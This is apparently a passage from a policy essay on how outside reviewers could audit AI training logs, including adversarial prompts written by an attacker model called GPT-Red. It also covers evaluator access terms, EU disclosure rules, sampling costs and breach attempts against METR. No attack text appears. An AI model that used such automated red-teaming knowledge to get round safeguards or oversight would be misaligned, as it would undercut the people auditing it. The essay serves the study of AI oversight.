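| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals |

Reinforcement learning transcripts contain generated text, so some generated training data are clearly in scope. It is less clear whether anyone will examine GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues say OpenAI uses GPT-Red to write adversarial prompts for its production models' reinforcement learning, so some of GPT-Red's attacks may appear in the run METR is studying. But OpenAI says the initial assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. An audit of GPT-Red's own training, including the drafts it tried on defenders, would probably need a separate agreement.

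Transluce's terms would also bar such an audit from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as GPT-Red. A reviewer under the same terms could report on GPT-5.6 but not on GPT-Red, the attacker behind much of its safety training. The complete findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

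Critics say these terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

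Conversations with employees help reviewers audit a log because an engineer may mention an abandoned run or a deleted file that the log doesn't show. Under Apollo Research's agreement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Apollo can publish what it learns this way only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

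Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to Anthropic, they made a more general pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. That pledge doesn't settle whether an auditor may read generated training data.

### What European rules require

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's July 2025 template covers all stages of training, including alignment. In a section on synthetic data, the provider states whether it generated any, in which form (such as text or images), and with which models. The attacks that GPT-Red wrote for GPT-5.6 would presumably count as synthetic data. If so, the public would learn from a truthful summary that another model had written some of the training data, but the summary would not have to include any of the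 attacks.

The EU's Code of Practice, which providers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, comes with a Model Documentation Form. The form lists synthetic data as a possible source of training data and asks how the provider obtained and selected its data. Regulators can request the form, but the provider doesn't have to publish it. Both documents ask for descriptions, so a provider could complete them accurately after deleting every generated prompt and verdict.

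The Code also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, ranging from only querying the model, with minimal information about it, to examining its internals, with comprehensive information. They treat access to the model separately from information about it. This distinction is useful here because an evaluator could have a defender's complete weights and still know nothing about the attacks the defender trained on.

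Other proposals would bring outsiders in earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint come too late to catch problems that arise during development. This is also a reason to keep a log, since an evaluator who arrives after training can examine only what the developer saved. Choi and colleagues' protocol for verifying training data would require a developer to keep the data and show them to a verifier, but it doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

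### Cost, secrecy and misuse

Outside review takes staff time, and Charnock and colleagues note that companies may lack people who know how to set up the safeguards. They suggest common standards, which would shorten negotiations, and a single employee to coordinate each review. Reading the records can take little time. At three minutes each, 299 records take about 15 hours.

Records from an attacker like GPT-Red would be much longer. If each came with 50 trial runs of 10,000 tokens, 299 records would contain about 150 million tokens, far more than people could read. The reviewers would need a language model to search the text, and they would have to measure how often it misses what they are looking for and enlarge the sample to compensate.

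Companies also worry that their methods will leak to competitors. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally carry knowledge between them, and METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Giving reviewers only the information they need reduces this risk. Random sampling also helps, since a reviewer who checks 299 records sees only 0.2% of a log of 153,600.

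The misuse objection is strongest against full release and against sending copies to reviewers. Attackers also target evaluators. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) reports in *Update on Security at METR* that the attempt failed. It believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but considers both near-misses. If reviewers read the log on the developer's premises and devices, there is no second copy to steal.

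Even when a reviewer reads the log on site, the public still has to trust the reviewer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. The developer could partly address this by publishing the hash, the randomly drawn record numbers and the reviewer's label for each record, while keeping the text on site. A second organisation could then read the same 299 records and publish its own labels. Readers would see how often the two reviewers disagreed without seeing any of the attacks.
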